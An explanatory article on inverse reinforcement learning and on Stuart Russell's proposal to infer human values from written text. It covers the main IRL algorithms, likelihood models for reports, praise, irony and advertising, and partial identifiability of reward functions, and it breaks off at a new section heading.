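# Inferring human values from text with inverse reinforcement learning

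## Inferring goals from behaviour, and the proposal to do it from text

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. The agent can be a person, an animal or a program. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses such as teaching a remote-controlled helicopter an expert pilot's manoeuvres, predicting taxi drivers' routes and anticipating how pedestrians will move. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who posed the problem in 1998, has also proposed a much broader use. People have written an enormous amount about what they do and how they judge what others do, and a machine that could read all of it might infer what humans value.

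Inferring goals from behaviour is appealing because the usual way of directing a machine, writing its goal down, is difficult. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A good driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could say how to weigh these aims against each other. Engineers often adjust such goals by hand until the machine's behaviour looks right, but demonstrating good driving is much easier. Russell illustrates the general difficulty of stating goals with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold.

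### States, actions, policies and rewards

Most work on IRL describes behaviour as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choices. For a woman walking to work, the *states* are the places she can be, such as home, the park, the high street and the office, and the *actions* are the turns she can take at each place. *Transition probabilities* give the chance that an action leads to each possible next state. For example, a left turn takes her into the park unless the gate is locked. A *reward function* assigns each state or action a number for how much she wants it, and a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* specifies which action she takes in each state, or how likely she is to take each one.

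The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it brings on average. Given a reward function, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest value. IRL starts from the same model without the reward function, adds *demonstrations* (recorded sequences of states and actions), and looks for the reward function that best explains them.

The early methods mostly write the reward as a weighted sum of features, so they only have to find a few weights. Suppose the walk through the park takes 25 minutes, ten of them under trees, and the walk along the street takes 20 minutes with no trees. If each minute of walking is worth −0.2 to the woman and each minute under trees adds 0.2, the park route is worth −5 + 2 = −3 and the street route −4. The park route is worth 1 more, so she prefers it.

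### From behaviour back to reward

The first algorithms assumed that the demonstrator behaved optimally. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set always includes the function that gives every state zero reward, since every policy is then equally good. To choose one function from the set, they looked for the one under which the demonstrated policy outscores the next best by the widest margin. If the woman takes the park every morning, the inferred preference for the park is as strong as the researcher's limits on the size of rewards allow.

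Abbeel and Ng turned the margin idea into a way of learning a task. They assume that the demonstrator is trying, perhaps imperfectly, to maximise a weighted sum of known features. Each policy has *feature expectations*, the average discounted total of each feature under that policy. For the walker, these are minutes on foot and minutes under trees. The procedure begins with an arbitrary policy and repeats two steps. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when no weights of bounded size give the demonstrator more than a small advantage. Some mixture of the listed policies then has nearly the same feature expectations as the demonstrator, and so earns nearly the same reward whatever the true weights are. Abbeel and Ng prove a sufficient number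 of demonstrations that depends on the number of features but not on the number of states.

This guarantee covers only performance. Abbeel and Ng state that their procedure may never recover the demonstrator's reward function. Suppose the woman takes the park on 73 mornings out of 100 and the street on the other 27. The procedure can match her by picking the park at random 73% of the time, which doesn't explain what she wants. If she always maximised a fixed reward, her split could be explained only by reward functions that give the two routes exactly equal value. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) similarly argue that margin methods suffer when no single reward function makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often, because people are imperfect and a model may leave out part of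 what they respond to.

Their remedy drops optimality and has the demonstrator choose better options more often. In the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a whole path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the same exponential over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce the demonstrator's average feature counts. The formula gives the one with maximum entropy, which adds no preference between paths beyond what those counts require, hence the name. As an assumption about how people choose, the exponential rule is called *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality.

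The walker's routes are worth −3 and −4. Their exponentials are 0.0498 and 0.0183, and the first is 73% of the sum, so the rule predicts a 73/27 split. The split depends only on the difference in value, so routes worth 10 and 9 would give the same result. A difference of 3 would give a split of about 95/5, and a difference of 0.1 would give a nearly even one. The rule therefore allows for mistakes but makes large ones rare.

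An observer who knows nothing of her tastes can work backwards from her choices, 73 park mornings and 27 street mornings. The difference in reward that makes this record most probable is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is 0.99, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.55 to 1.44. Ten mornings, split seven to three, would give an estimate of 0.85 and an interval from −0.5 to 2.2, so the observer could not be sure which route she prefers. The split alone also isn't enough to determine both her weight on time and her weight on trees. A woman indifferent to time who values each minute under trees at 0.1 would behave identically on these two routes. To tell the two women apart, the observer would need to see them choose between routes that trade time against trees in a different proportion.

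The same inference requires a computer on a real road network. Ziebart and colleagues raise the weight of a feature when the demonstrated paths contain more of it than the model predicts, lower it when they contain less, and stop when the two agree. They tested this on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks, on a map of more than 300,000 road segments. The fitted model was given the start and end of trips it had not been trained on. Its most likely route matched an average of 78.8% of the driver's route by distance, compared with 75.3% for a margin method and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. This is a modest improvement in prediction. The learned weights could not be checked against the drivers' true preferences, because nobody had a record of them.

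A later refinement, maximum causal entropy IRL, properly handles environments with random outcomes by letting each choice depend only on what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the exponential rule and change the form of the answer. In place of a single reward function they compute a probability for every candidate, using Bayes' theorem:

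P(reward function | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward function) × P(reward function)

The last term, the *prior*, is how plausible each reward function was before the behaviour was observed. The term before it, the *likelihood*, is how probable the behaviour would be if that reward function were the true one. In this model, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(α × Q), where Q is the most reward the agent can expect after taking that action and α is the researcher's confidence in the agent's competence. When α is zero the agent picks at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always picking the best action. Because α multiplies the reward, the walker's 73/27 split shows only that α times the difference in reward is about 1. The estimate of 1 above is for α = 1, and an observer who thought her twice as reliable would estimate the difference as a half.

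Suppose the observer considers two hypotheses, that she prefers the park by 1 or that she prefers the street by 1, and thinks them equally likely. Each park morning multiplies the odds that she prefers the park by e, about 2.7, and each street morning divides them by e. The park hypothesis has a probability of 73% after one park morning and 95% after three in a row. An observer who began by thinking park-lovers rare, at odds of 1 to 99, would need five park mornings in a row to consider the park hypothesis more likely than not.

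The prior also lets researchers use outside knowledge, such as an expectation that most states are worth nothing or that only a few are goals. Ramachandran and Amir proved that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the single most probable reward function under one particular prior, which favours rewards near zero. The older method therefore already relied on an assumption about which goals are likely.

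Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise its total reward and that its policy does not change over time. A walker who tries routes to find out what they are like violates the first assumption, and one whose tastes change violates the second. In their experiments, their method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's did, but the demonstrators were simulated agents that fell slightly short of optimal play, and people behave much less regularly than that.

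Small choices in how the likelihood is defined also affect which goals are inferred. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes, where the first fork leads either to one of them or to a second fork between the other two. Their rule compares whole paths and gives each route a probability of one third. A rule that compares actions at each fork, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, gives the first route a probability of one half and the others one quarter each. Fitting the two rules to the same drivers would therefore lead to different conclusions about what those drivers want.

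### Copying and inferring

A simpler way to learn from people is to copy them by recording what the demonstrator does in each state and training a program to do the same. Abbeel and Ng note that most earlier methods worked like this. On a highway, repeating an expert's path fails because the traffic is different every time. A reward function carries over better. If the woman moves to another city, a copy of her policy is useless because it consists of turns in streets she no longer walks, but her two weights still apply. Offered a canal path of 30 minutes with 20 under trees (worth −2) and a road of 22 minutes with none (worth −4.4), she should take the canal about 92 mornings in 100. Arora and Doshi add that a small change in the environment, such as actions misfiring more often, can spoil a copied policy while leaving the reward function intact.

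People can also inspect a reward function. Ziebart and colleagues converted their drivers' weights into seconds, so anyone can read the penalty for a type of road or a turn. Each extra road segment, for instance, carried a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds. This requires named features, and when a neural network represents the reward, as in some later work, there is no list of named features and their weights to read.

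Finally, a machine that has inferred a person's reward can do better by that reward than the person did. The woman takes the park on 73 mornings in 100 and the street on the other 27, which earns her −3.27 on average. A planner using her weights would take the park every day and earn −3. This is an improvement only if her 27 street mornings were mistakes. If she took the street when it rained, and the model has no feature for rain, the planner would send her through the park on rainy days, when she prefers the street.

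### Russell's proposal

In talks, essays and interviews, Russell has argued for learning values from the written record. He starts from a different design for machines in general. In his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human values, that it should begin uncertain what they are, and that it should learn about them mainly by observing human choices. By values he means "whatever it is that the human would prefer their life to be like". The machine would learn these values through IRL. In an essay for the website Edge, Russell describes a household robot that watches its owner make coffee in the morning. The robot learns that its owner wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

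Watching one owner in a kitchen provides little evidence about human values, and text could provide more. Russell said in 2017 that machines could not yet read with understanding, but he expects them to learn to, and soon afterwards to have read everything humans have ever written. Language models have since made the first prediction much more plausible. But all the algorithms above take in states and actions, together with a model of what each action leads to. Novels and newspapers don't label these, so a machine would have to infer them from the text.

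Russell next claims that the written record contains the right material. In the talk, he says most writing is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". The reactions in that description matter as much as the actions, because the standard algorithms use only the actions. In the Edge essay he calls the evidence about people's attitudes to actions crucial, and compares it with customary international law, which looks at what states habitually do when they act from a sense of obligation. A machine that uses this evidence has to assume that writers report conduct more or less faithfully and that the anger or approval they record reflects what people care about. It also has to allow for who gets written about. When the TED host asked about machines reading literature, Russell said that books are "very biased in the evidence they contain", because they are full of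 kings, princes and elite white men. He said the machine's design would have it interpret the evidence correctly, but did not explain how.

People behave badly, and a machine that copied the behaviour it read about would behave badly too. Russell proposes that the machine instead infer what people want from what they do. From a passport official who takes bribes to feed a family and send the children to school, it should learn that the official cares about the children, and help with their schooling. People also make mistakes. Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, made a move that lost him a game, but that does not mean he wanted to lose. Russell says the machine must therefore "invert through a model of human cognition" that includes people's limits. Noisy rationality is the simplest such model, and he expects the real one to be very complicated. The inference depends on this model,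 because a machine with a poor model of human error would treat mistakes as evidence of what people want.

Reading gives the machine a starting point for dealing with particular people. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell describes the plan in Bayesian terms. Novels show characters making choices and sometimes reveal their motives directly, and from these and other books a machine could build a general prior about human preferences. It then refines the prior for each person it meets. For example, if it learns that someone is a vegan who voted for Donald Trump, it has to fit a model to both facts. This works to the extent that people's values overlap enough for the prior to be a useful first guess about a stranger.

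Russell says the most difficult part is probably that the machine must also serve more than one person. In one of his examples, an assistant delays the secretary-general's plane so that its owner can get to an anniversary dinner. In another, an assistant leaves its hungry owner to cook their own meal because people in South Sudan need help more. No amount of text can settle how to weigh one person's preferences against another's, and Russell looks to economists, sociologists and moral philosophers for an answer.

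The last step is a precaution against mistakes in all the others. Russell would give the machine very broad priors over human values and make it averse to risk, so that before taking any serious action it would hold a long conversation with people and explore their literature and history. In a related scheme, cooperative IRL, the person knows that the machine is learning and has a reason to teach it. Russell's precaution works only if the prior gives some weight to the values people really have, and if a wrong model does not make the machine confident too early.

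In the Edge essay, Russell gives several reasons for optimism, including the quantity of data and the economic incentive to solve the problem as machines move into homes and workplaces. He also thinks that learning human values is not intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works. This is his most contestable claim, because observations sooner or later contradict a wrong belief about the world but may never contradict a wrong reward function. Computing the error measure that Arora and Doshi recommend for IRL also requires already knowing the true reward.

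## What a piece of writing shows about values

IRL needs a behavioural model, a rule that links what a person wants to what they do. For the woman walking to work, the behaviour was her choice of route. A text is less straightforward because it can reflect the behaviour of several people. For example, a local newspaper might print this sentence: "An honest post office clerk has returned a lost wallet to its owner with all £75 still inside."

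The clerk chose what to do with the wallet, and the reporter chose what to write about it. The word "honest" expresses a judgement that the reporter presumably expects readers to share. A learning program could therefore use the sentence as a report of someone's conduct, as an act by its author or as a verdict on how people should behave. Each use needs its own likelihood, because each depends on a different choice.

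### Human signals as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general method for constructing such likelihoods. They treat anything people do that carries information about their goals as an approximately rational choice from a set of options. Their examples come from robotics. Someone who switches a robot off, for instance, has chosen between pressing the button and leaving it alone. The robot can't assign a reward to the button press itself, so it compares the outcomes, which are staying where it is and carrying on with its plan. It can then infer that the person preferred stopping to the plan.

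The recipe needs the set of options, C, and a *grounding function*, which maps each option c to the course of events it leads to. Let r(c) be the reward of that course of events, or the average reward if the option could lead to several. The probability that the person chooses c is then

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in C

β measures how reliably the person picks better options, as α does in Ramachandran and Amir's model. This rule extends noisy rationality, which gave the walker's 73/27 split, from routes to any kind of signal. Jeon and colleagues justify it with a maximum-entropy argument like the one used for the taxi-driver model. They assume the person settles for options that fall short of the best by some average amount.

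When the signal is language, the options are the things the person could have said. A robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would probably have said so. Suppose the robot can take nine dry routes or stand still, and the person values standing still at 1 and everything else at 0. If the robot is equally likely to pick any of the ten, the water instruction is worth 0.1 on average, while "Stay where you are" is worth 1. With β at 3, a person choosing between these two instructions would say "Stay where you are" about 94% of the time. A robot that hears the water instruction therefore has good evidence that the person wants something else. Jeon and colleagues point out that their method, applied to language, is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners infer more than a speaker literally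 says.

### The clerk's conduct

A text that reports conduct is a second-hand demonstration. Its likelihood sums over everything the clerk might have done:

P(report | clerk's values) = sum over acts of P(report | act) × P(act | clerk's values)

Ordinary IRL uses P(act | clerk's values). P(report | act) describes the reporter, who may make mistakes or invent things. If the reporter is accurate, only one act contributes to the sum, and the learner can treat the clerk's decision as if it had observed it directly. The learner can generalize less safely to other clerks, because newspapers rarely report on clerks who keep a wallet.

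Even an accurate report of what a clerk did doesn't show why the clerk did it. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 "lost" wallets at the counters of banks, hotels, post offices, police stations and similar places in 40 countries, and recorded whether anyone contacted the owner. Staff did so for 40% of wallets without money and 51% of wallets containing about $13. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, the inferred reward for contacting the owner is 0.41 lower than for doing nothing when the wallet has no money, and 0.04 higher when it has money that staff could have kept.

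Cohn and colleagues explain whether people report a lost wallet with four considerations: the gain from keeping it, the effort of contacting the owner, concern for the owner and dislike of feeling like a thief. They could separate some of these because they controlled the wallets' contents. A key is valuable only to the owner, and in three countries adding one raised the share of wallets that staff reported by 9.2 percentage points, which they attribute to concern for the owner. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money, but adding a key made no reliable difference to that feeling.

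Someone reading the newspaper learns about only one clerk and one wallet, so they can't make this kind of comparison. The clerk's reasons still matter for predicting what the clerk will do next. A clerk who worries about owners would probably return a lost set of keys, but one who mainly dislikes feeling like a thief might leave it in a drawer.

When a text leaves motives unstated, a language model inferring them may fall back on its own habits. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compared people's explanations with those of Google's Gemma 4 12B for a story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, depending on whether and how the employee reported them. The model gave such a motive in at most 1%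 of its answers. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the model's share rose to between 55% and 93%.

In a similar story about a doctor, Gemma and four of Anthropic's Claude models rated a whistleblower as less self-interested and more concerned for others than people did. Wu and Shi also measured Gemma's internal state and found little sign of the malice missing from its answers, so a researcher could not recover it there. The stories are invented, so no true motive exists to show whether the people or the models were right. But a program that learned values through such a model would infer kinder motives than human readers do.

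### The reporter's choice of words

Seen as an act, the sentence is evidence about its author. The options are the other things the reporter might have written, and each leads to some effect on readers:

P(text | author's goals) = exp(β × U(text)) / sum of exp(β × U(text′)) over every text′ the author might have written

U(text) = w(inform) × what readers learn + w(please) × how much they like it + w(persuade) × how far it moves them to do what the author wants

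Inferring an author's goals then means estimating the weights. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model of polite speech that psychologists had earlier fitted to people. In the original experiment, people chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's cake, given the speaker's true opinion, rated in hearts. Those trying to be both informative and kind tended to describe a terrible creation indirectly, with phrases such as "not amazing". The model has one weight for being informative, one for being kind, and one for appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. For people, the weight on appearances was 0.62 when their goal was to be informative and 0.44 when it was to be kind, roughly half of the total in each case. What people say about a cake is therefore evidence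 both of what they think and of how they want to come across.

In the newspaper sentence, the word "still" makes sense only if readers might have expected the money to be gone, so the reporter probably thinks that many people would have taken it. Calling the clerk "honest" suggests that the reporter approves of returning wallets, or thinks readers do and wants to please them. Neither word is much evidence of what the reporter would do with a lost wallet.

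The evidence about readers is even less direct, because it depends on the reporter's beliefs about them. A newspaper that prints such stories for years and keeps selling has probably judged its readers correctly, but one sentence isn't enough to establish that.

### Praise and blame

"Honest" is also a verdict. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people reward and punish others according to how their performance compares with expectations. They therefore treat praise as a choice between what happened and what the person had expected to happen:

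P(praise | values) = exp(β × r(act)) / [exp(β × r(act)) + exp(β × r(expected act))]

Suppose a reader thinks returning a wallet is better than keeping it by 2, and β is 1. If the reader expected the clerk to keep the wallet, the probability that they praise the clerk for returning it is 88%. If they expected the clerk to return it, the probability is 50%, the same as for a reader who doesn't care whether wallets are returned, so praise for expected behaviour gives no information about values in this model.

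Expectations can also be wrong. When Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict how many wallets would be returned in the United States, the average guesses were 73% for an empty wallet and 55% for one with about $94. But across the United States, Britain and Poland, staff reported 46% of empty wallets and 72% of those with $94. If the reader above shared these expectations, the probability of praise would be about 63% for returning the empty wallet and 71% for returning the full one. A program that ignored expectations would infer that the reader cares more about honesty when the sum is large, although the reader's values are identical in both cases. The formula also doesn't account for readers who say nothing, which is the most common response to a news item.

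Verdicts vary in strength, and *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method that uses this variation. In the study, 104 pairs of people played an online game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes. The other, the teacher, could see that each shape was worth between −10 and 10 points and sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. A shape's colour determined whether it gained or lost points, and its form determined how many.

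The method scores how positive or negative each remark is and works out which features of the game it concerns. "Good job" concerns whatever the learner has just collected. "Top left would have been better" concerns the shapes in that corner, and "I think Yellow is bad" concerns yellow shapes. The method then fits the teacher's values by linear regression:

sentiment of the remark = sum of (feature × the teacher's weight on it) + random noise

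This formula is a likelihood, the probability of a remark's sentiment given a set of weights. Sumers and colleagues combine it with a prior in which each weight is probably between −10 and 10. Their software scored the remark "The light-blue squares are high valued" at +13. With their settings, that one remark moves the estimated value of a light-blue square from 0 to about 12.7, so the program treats the sentiment of a teacher's remark as an almost exact measure of value.

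They then paired 148 new people with three versions of the program and measured each version's score as a percentage of the best possible. The literal version described above averaged 34.7%, and a small neural network trained to predict the values directly from remarks averaged 35.0%. A "pragmatic" version, which adds two assumptions about what teachers leave unsaid to the literal one, averaged 42.8%. This closed most of the gap between the literal version and the human learners in the original game, who averaged 44.3% and had the advantage of seeing their score. The pragmatic version assumes that a remark with no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", is praise, and that features the teacher doesn't mention probably aren't worth having.

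These teachers were trying to teach, and they could describe everything that mattered with a few words for colours and shapes. Newspaper readers who call a clerk honest are usually not instructing anyone, and they may not do what they praise in others.

Jeon and colleagues combine several signals from one person by multiplying their likelihoods, which assumes that the signals are independent once the reward function is fixed. The wallet sentence violates this assumption because the same reporter supplied both the account and the praise. The likelihoods from this sentence also concern different people's values, so multiplying them makes sense only if the clerk, the reporter and the readers want much the same things.

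### Fiction, irony and advertising

If the wallet sentence comes from a novel, no real clerk returned anything, so the likelihood for conduct no longer applies to a real person. But the author still chose to write the sentence, and because novelists usually want their characters to be believable, it is some evidence of what the author thinks a clerk like this would do. If the clerk later prospers because of the good deed, the plot may also show that the author approves of it. One advantage of fiction over news is that a novelist can state the clerk's motive with authority, while a reporter has to ask or guess.

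A sarcastic sentence expresses the opposite of its literal judgment. Suppose readers already know that a clerk kept a lost wallet, and a columnist writes "What an honest clerk." Read literally, the line praises theft, and a program that scored only the words would probably record it as approval. Suppose also that one columnist in a hundred approves of keeping lost wallets and that half of those would write the line sincerely, while one in twenty of the others would write it sarcastically. The odds are then about ten to one that the columnist is being sarcastic. To infer this, the program needs information about what the clerk did, which the line doesn't mention. It also needs a prior estimate of how few people approve of theft, which is the sort of fact it was meant to learn from text.

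Advertising changes what the author stands to gain. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, use a model in which a speaker chooses words to maximise

λ × the listener's gain + (1 − λ) × the speaker's gain

where λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. A listener who knows roughly what the speaker earns from a recommendation can work backwards to how good the product is likely to be. If the wallet sentence appears in an advertisement for the post office, and the post office would have printed it whether or not the wallet came back, it is no evidence at all about the clerk. It is still evidence that the post office thinks customers value honesty.

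Wu and colleagues tested whether language models discount self-interested speakers in this way. In simple stories that stated who was recommending a product and what they earned from it, the judgements of models without extended reasoning correlated with the formula's predictions at above 0.78. For 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, the correlation was below 0.2, though it rose substantially when the prompt drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the texts in a corpus are much more like the YouTube segments than the simple stories, because they seldom state what the author stood to gain.

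### What the author might have written instead

All these choice formulas divide by a sum over the options. A map lists the walker's options, but nobody can list all the sentences a reporter might have written. Only those the reporter could really have used are relevant, and they depend on what the reporter knew, the space available, what the editor would accept and what the law allows. Jeon and colleagues warn that relying on a set of options nobody observes is risky for this reason.

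The conclusion can depend on which alternatives the program assumes the writer had. If the newspaper's house style requires reporters to call every such clerk honest, the word had a probability of 1 whatever the reporter thought, and a program should infer nothing from it. Counting rewordings as separate options can also distort the result. Suppose a program's list contains nine ways of praising the clerk and one neutral way of reporting the facts. Under the formula, a reporter who is indifferent between them will praise the clerk nine times out of ten, so actual praise will be only weak evidence of the reporter's values.

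*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a learner is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because they didn't notice the larger, cheaper bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags concludes that they like bright packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations, the worst errors occurred when only the learner considered the best option and the person had options the learner didn't know about. The learner could then infer the opposite of the truth. A program reading the newspaper could make a mistake like the robot's if it assumed that the reporter knew the clerk's motive and left it out as unimportant.

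A rough list of alternatives works when the setting is narrow enough. For *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built a flight-booking game for pairs of online workers. One played a customer with assigned preferences over eight features of a flight, such as its airline and price, and the other played an assistant who didn't know the preferences. In each of up to six rounds, both players saw three new flights. The customer described the best one in the first round, and after that the assistant could either guess or ask for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and asking lost 20, so customers had a reason to say things that would help in later rounds. Lin and colleagues collected 2,568 remarks from 813 games and set aside the 91 highest-scoring games for testing.

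The usual approach first translates language into actions, then applies IRL to those actions. Suppose a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also the most expensive. From the choice alone, a program might infer that the customer likes expensive flights. But "the expensive flight" would have identified it equally well, so the word "JetBlue" suggests that the customer cares about the airline. The model of Lin and colleagues assumes that customers choose their words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe their tastes for later, with equal weight on each aim. The alternative wordings it considers come from a fixed set of short remarks made in other games.

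They tested each method by asking how often its estimate of the preferences picked the customer's best flight from three new ones, where guessing would succeed a third of the time:

| Method | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
| Language to action, then IRL | 52.8% |
| Words as descriptions of tastes only | 57.8% |
| Both combined | 59.1% |
| Two of the eight preferences known exactly, the rest unknown | 51.5% |
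| Three of the eight preferences known exactly, the rest unknown | 60.2% |

Most of the improvement over the usual approach came from using the words as evidence. Adding the choice of flight contributed only 1.3 points more. Two versions that inferred preferences directly from a remark, without computing how probable it was among other possible remarks, scored only 53.6% and 52.7%. The best method still did slightly worse than exact knowledge of three preferences would. Some remarks are ambiguous in a way the model can't resolve. "I like the cheap jetblue flight" might express a general liking for JetBlue or merely point to one of the three flights. A program that always used the right one of the two kinds of evidence would have reached 62.9%.

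Lin and colleagues could measure all this because they had assigned the preferences themselves, and their stock of remarks worked because every customer was describing flights. For general text, a language model might supply the alternatives, since it can estimate how likely any wording is in a given context. Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023) tried this on a small scale in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*. Someone who reads that some of the guests left usually infers that not all did, because the writer could have written "all". Language models' estimates of how strongly readers would expect the stronger word predicted how often people drew the inference. Across different pairs of words, the prediction held up only when Hu and colleagues compared meanings rather than exact wordings, which suggests that a list of alternatives should count the nine ways of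 praising the clerk as one. Their test covered single words, where the stronger alternative is easy to name. A reporter's alternatives include whole stories, and the published newspapers used to train a model contain few of the stories that reporters considered and dropped.

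## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

Choosing the right likelihood for a text is difficult, and even a perfect choice would leave people's goals partly unknown. An observer of the woman walking to work could have an endless record of her mornings, an accurate map and the correct rule linking what she wants to what she does, and many reward functions would still fit the record equally well. This is *partial identifiability*, meaning that the data narrow the reward function to a set but cannot single one out. How much harm this does depends on what the functions in the set have in common and on where someone intends to use the inferred reward function.

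### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change which choices are better than others. If the woman receives an extra 5 at every step of her life, with a discount factor of 0.9, her discounted total rises by 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50 under every policy. The extra has to apply at every step, including those she spends at her desk, because an extra 5 only for each minute of walking would give her a reason to take long routes.

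Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) compares this to counting money in cents instead of dollars. The paper treats four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 as equivalent to four states worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first list into the second.

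If the woman is noisily rational, her 73/27 split determines only the product of her consistency, β, and the difference in reward. Observing her on more mornings would not separate β from the reward difference. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who assumes the wrong β still ranks all the woman's policies correctly, because the error only rescales the reward.

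That is good enough for serving one person, but not for comparing one person with another. If her neighbour also splits 73/27, the two records don't show which of them would mind more if the council closed the park. And if the observer knows neither how many mistakes she makes nor what kind, many more reward functions fit her behaviour.

*Potential shaping* is a less obvious change. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and alters the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a:

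R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Reduce the woman's journey to a choice between going straight to the office by the street, worth 0, and going through the park in two steps. Stepping into the park is worth 1 and leaving it for the office is worth 0. With γ at 0.9, the park route is worth 1 more than the street, which gives the 73/27 split when β is 1. Now give the park a potential of 20 or −20, and leave home and the office at 0:

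| Potential of the park | Entering the park | Leaving for the office | Park route, γ = 0.9 | Park route, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 19 | −20 | 1 | 3 |
| −20 | −17 | 20 | 1 | −1 |

The rows describe three women. The first mildly enjoys stepping into the park, the second loves arriving there and hates to leave, and the third dreads the place and is overjoyed to get out. With a discount factor of 0.9, all three behave identically, because each state's potential is added to the total when a woman arrives and subtracted when she leaves. Over a whole journey, the total changes only by minus the potential of the starting point, which is the same for every route. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential.

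### What each kind of behaviour leaves open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measure how much freedom remains. Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied, which is the idea behind maximum causal entropy IRL. They take any policy that gives every action some chance, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function then makes that policy the agent's best and v(s) the value of being in state s:

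r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that a may lead to)

π(a | s) is the probability of the action and λ is the weight on variety. Since v can be anything, behaviour reveals nothing directly about how good the agent finds its situation. The count of unknowns gives the same result. In a town with four places and three possible turns at each, a reward function consists of 12 numbers. The policy supplies only eight, because the three probabilities at each place have to add up to 1. Four numbers remain free, one for each place. Setting v to zero everywhere makes the reward λ times the log-probability of each action, so that the woman simply wants to do whatever she does, and the same recipe would turn any language model's probabilities into a trivial reward for text.

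Skalse and Abate let the reward depend on where an action leads as well as on the action, which creates another way for different rewards to produce the same behaviour. Suppose a bus takes the woman to the park half the time and to the market the other half, and the observer infers from how often she boards it that boarding is worth 1 to her. The park could be worth 2 and the market 0, or the other way round, or the park −10 and the market 12. The average is 1 in every case, so she boards equally often as long as the odds stay the same.

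They prove that noisily rational behaviour, like maximum-causal-entropy behaviour, determines the reward function except for exactly these two kinds of change, potential shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. Neither change affects how policies compare, so all the reward functions that fit the record rank policies in the same order. The ambiguity therefore does no harm if a machine learns from the woman in her own town and acts for her there with the same discount factor.

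Perfectly optimal behaviour reveals less about a person's values than behaviour with some mistakes. If the woman can also take a canal path but always takes the best route, through the park, the observer never learns whether she would take the street or the canal if the park closed. A noisily rational woman for whom the park, street and canal are worth 2, 1 and 0 would take them on about 67, 24 and 9 mornings in 100. From her lapses, the observer can infer that she prefers the street to the canal and predict that she would take the street 73% of the time if the park closed. Skalse and Abate prove that, in all but the smallest environments, optimal behaviour identifies the best policies but not the order of the rest. The observer can get even the best policies wrong if two routes are equally good and she only ever takes one, since the observer may conclude that the other is worse. Mistakes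 are useful evidence about values, provided that the model of how people make them is right.

### Using the reward somewhere else

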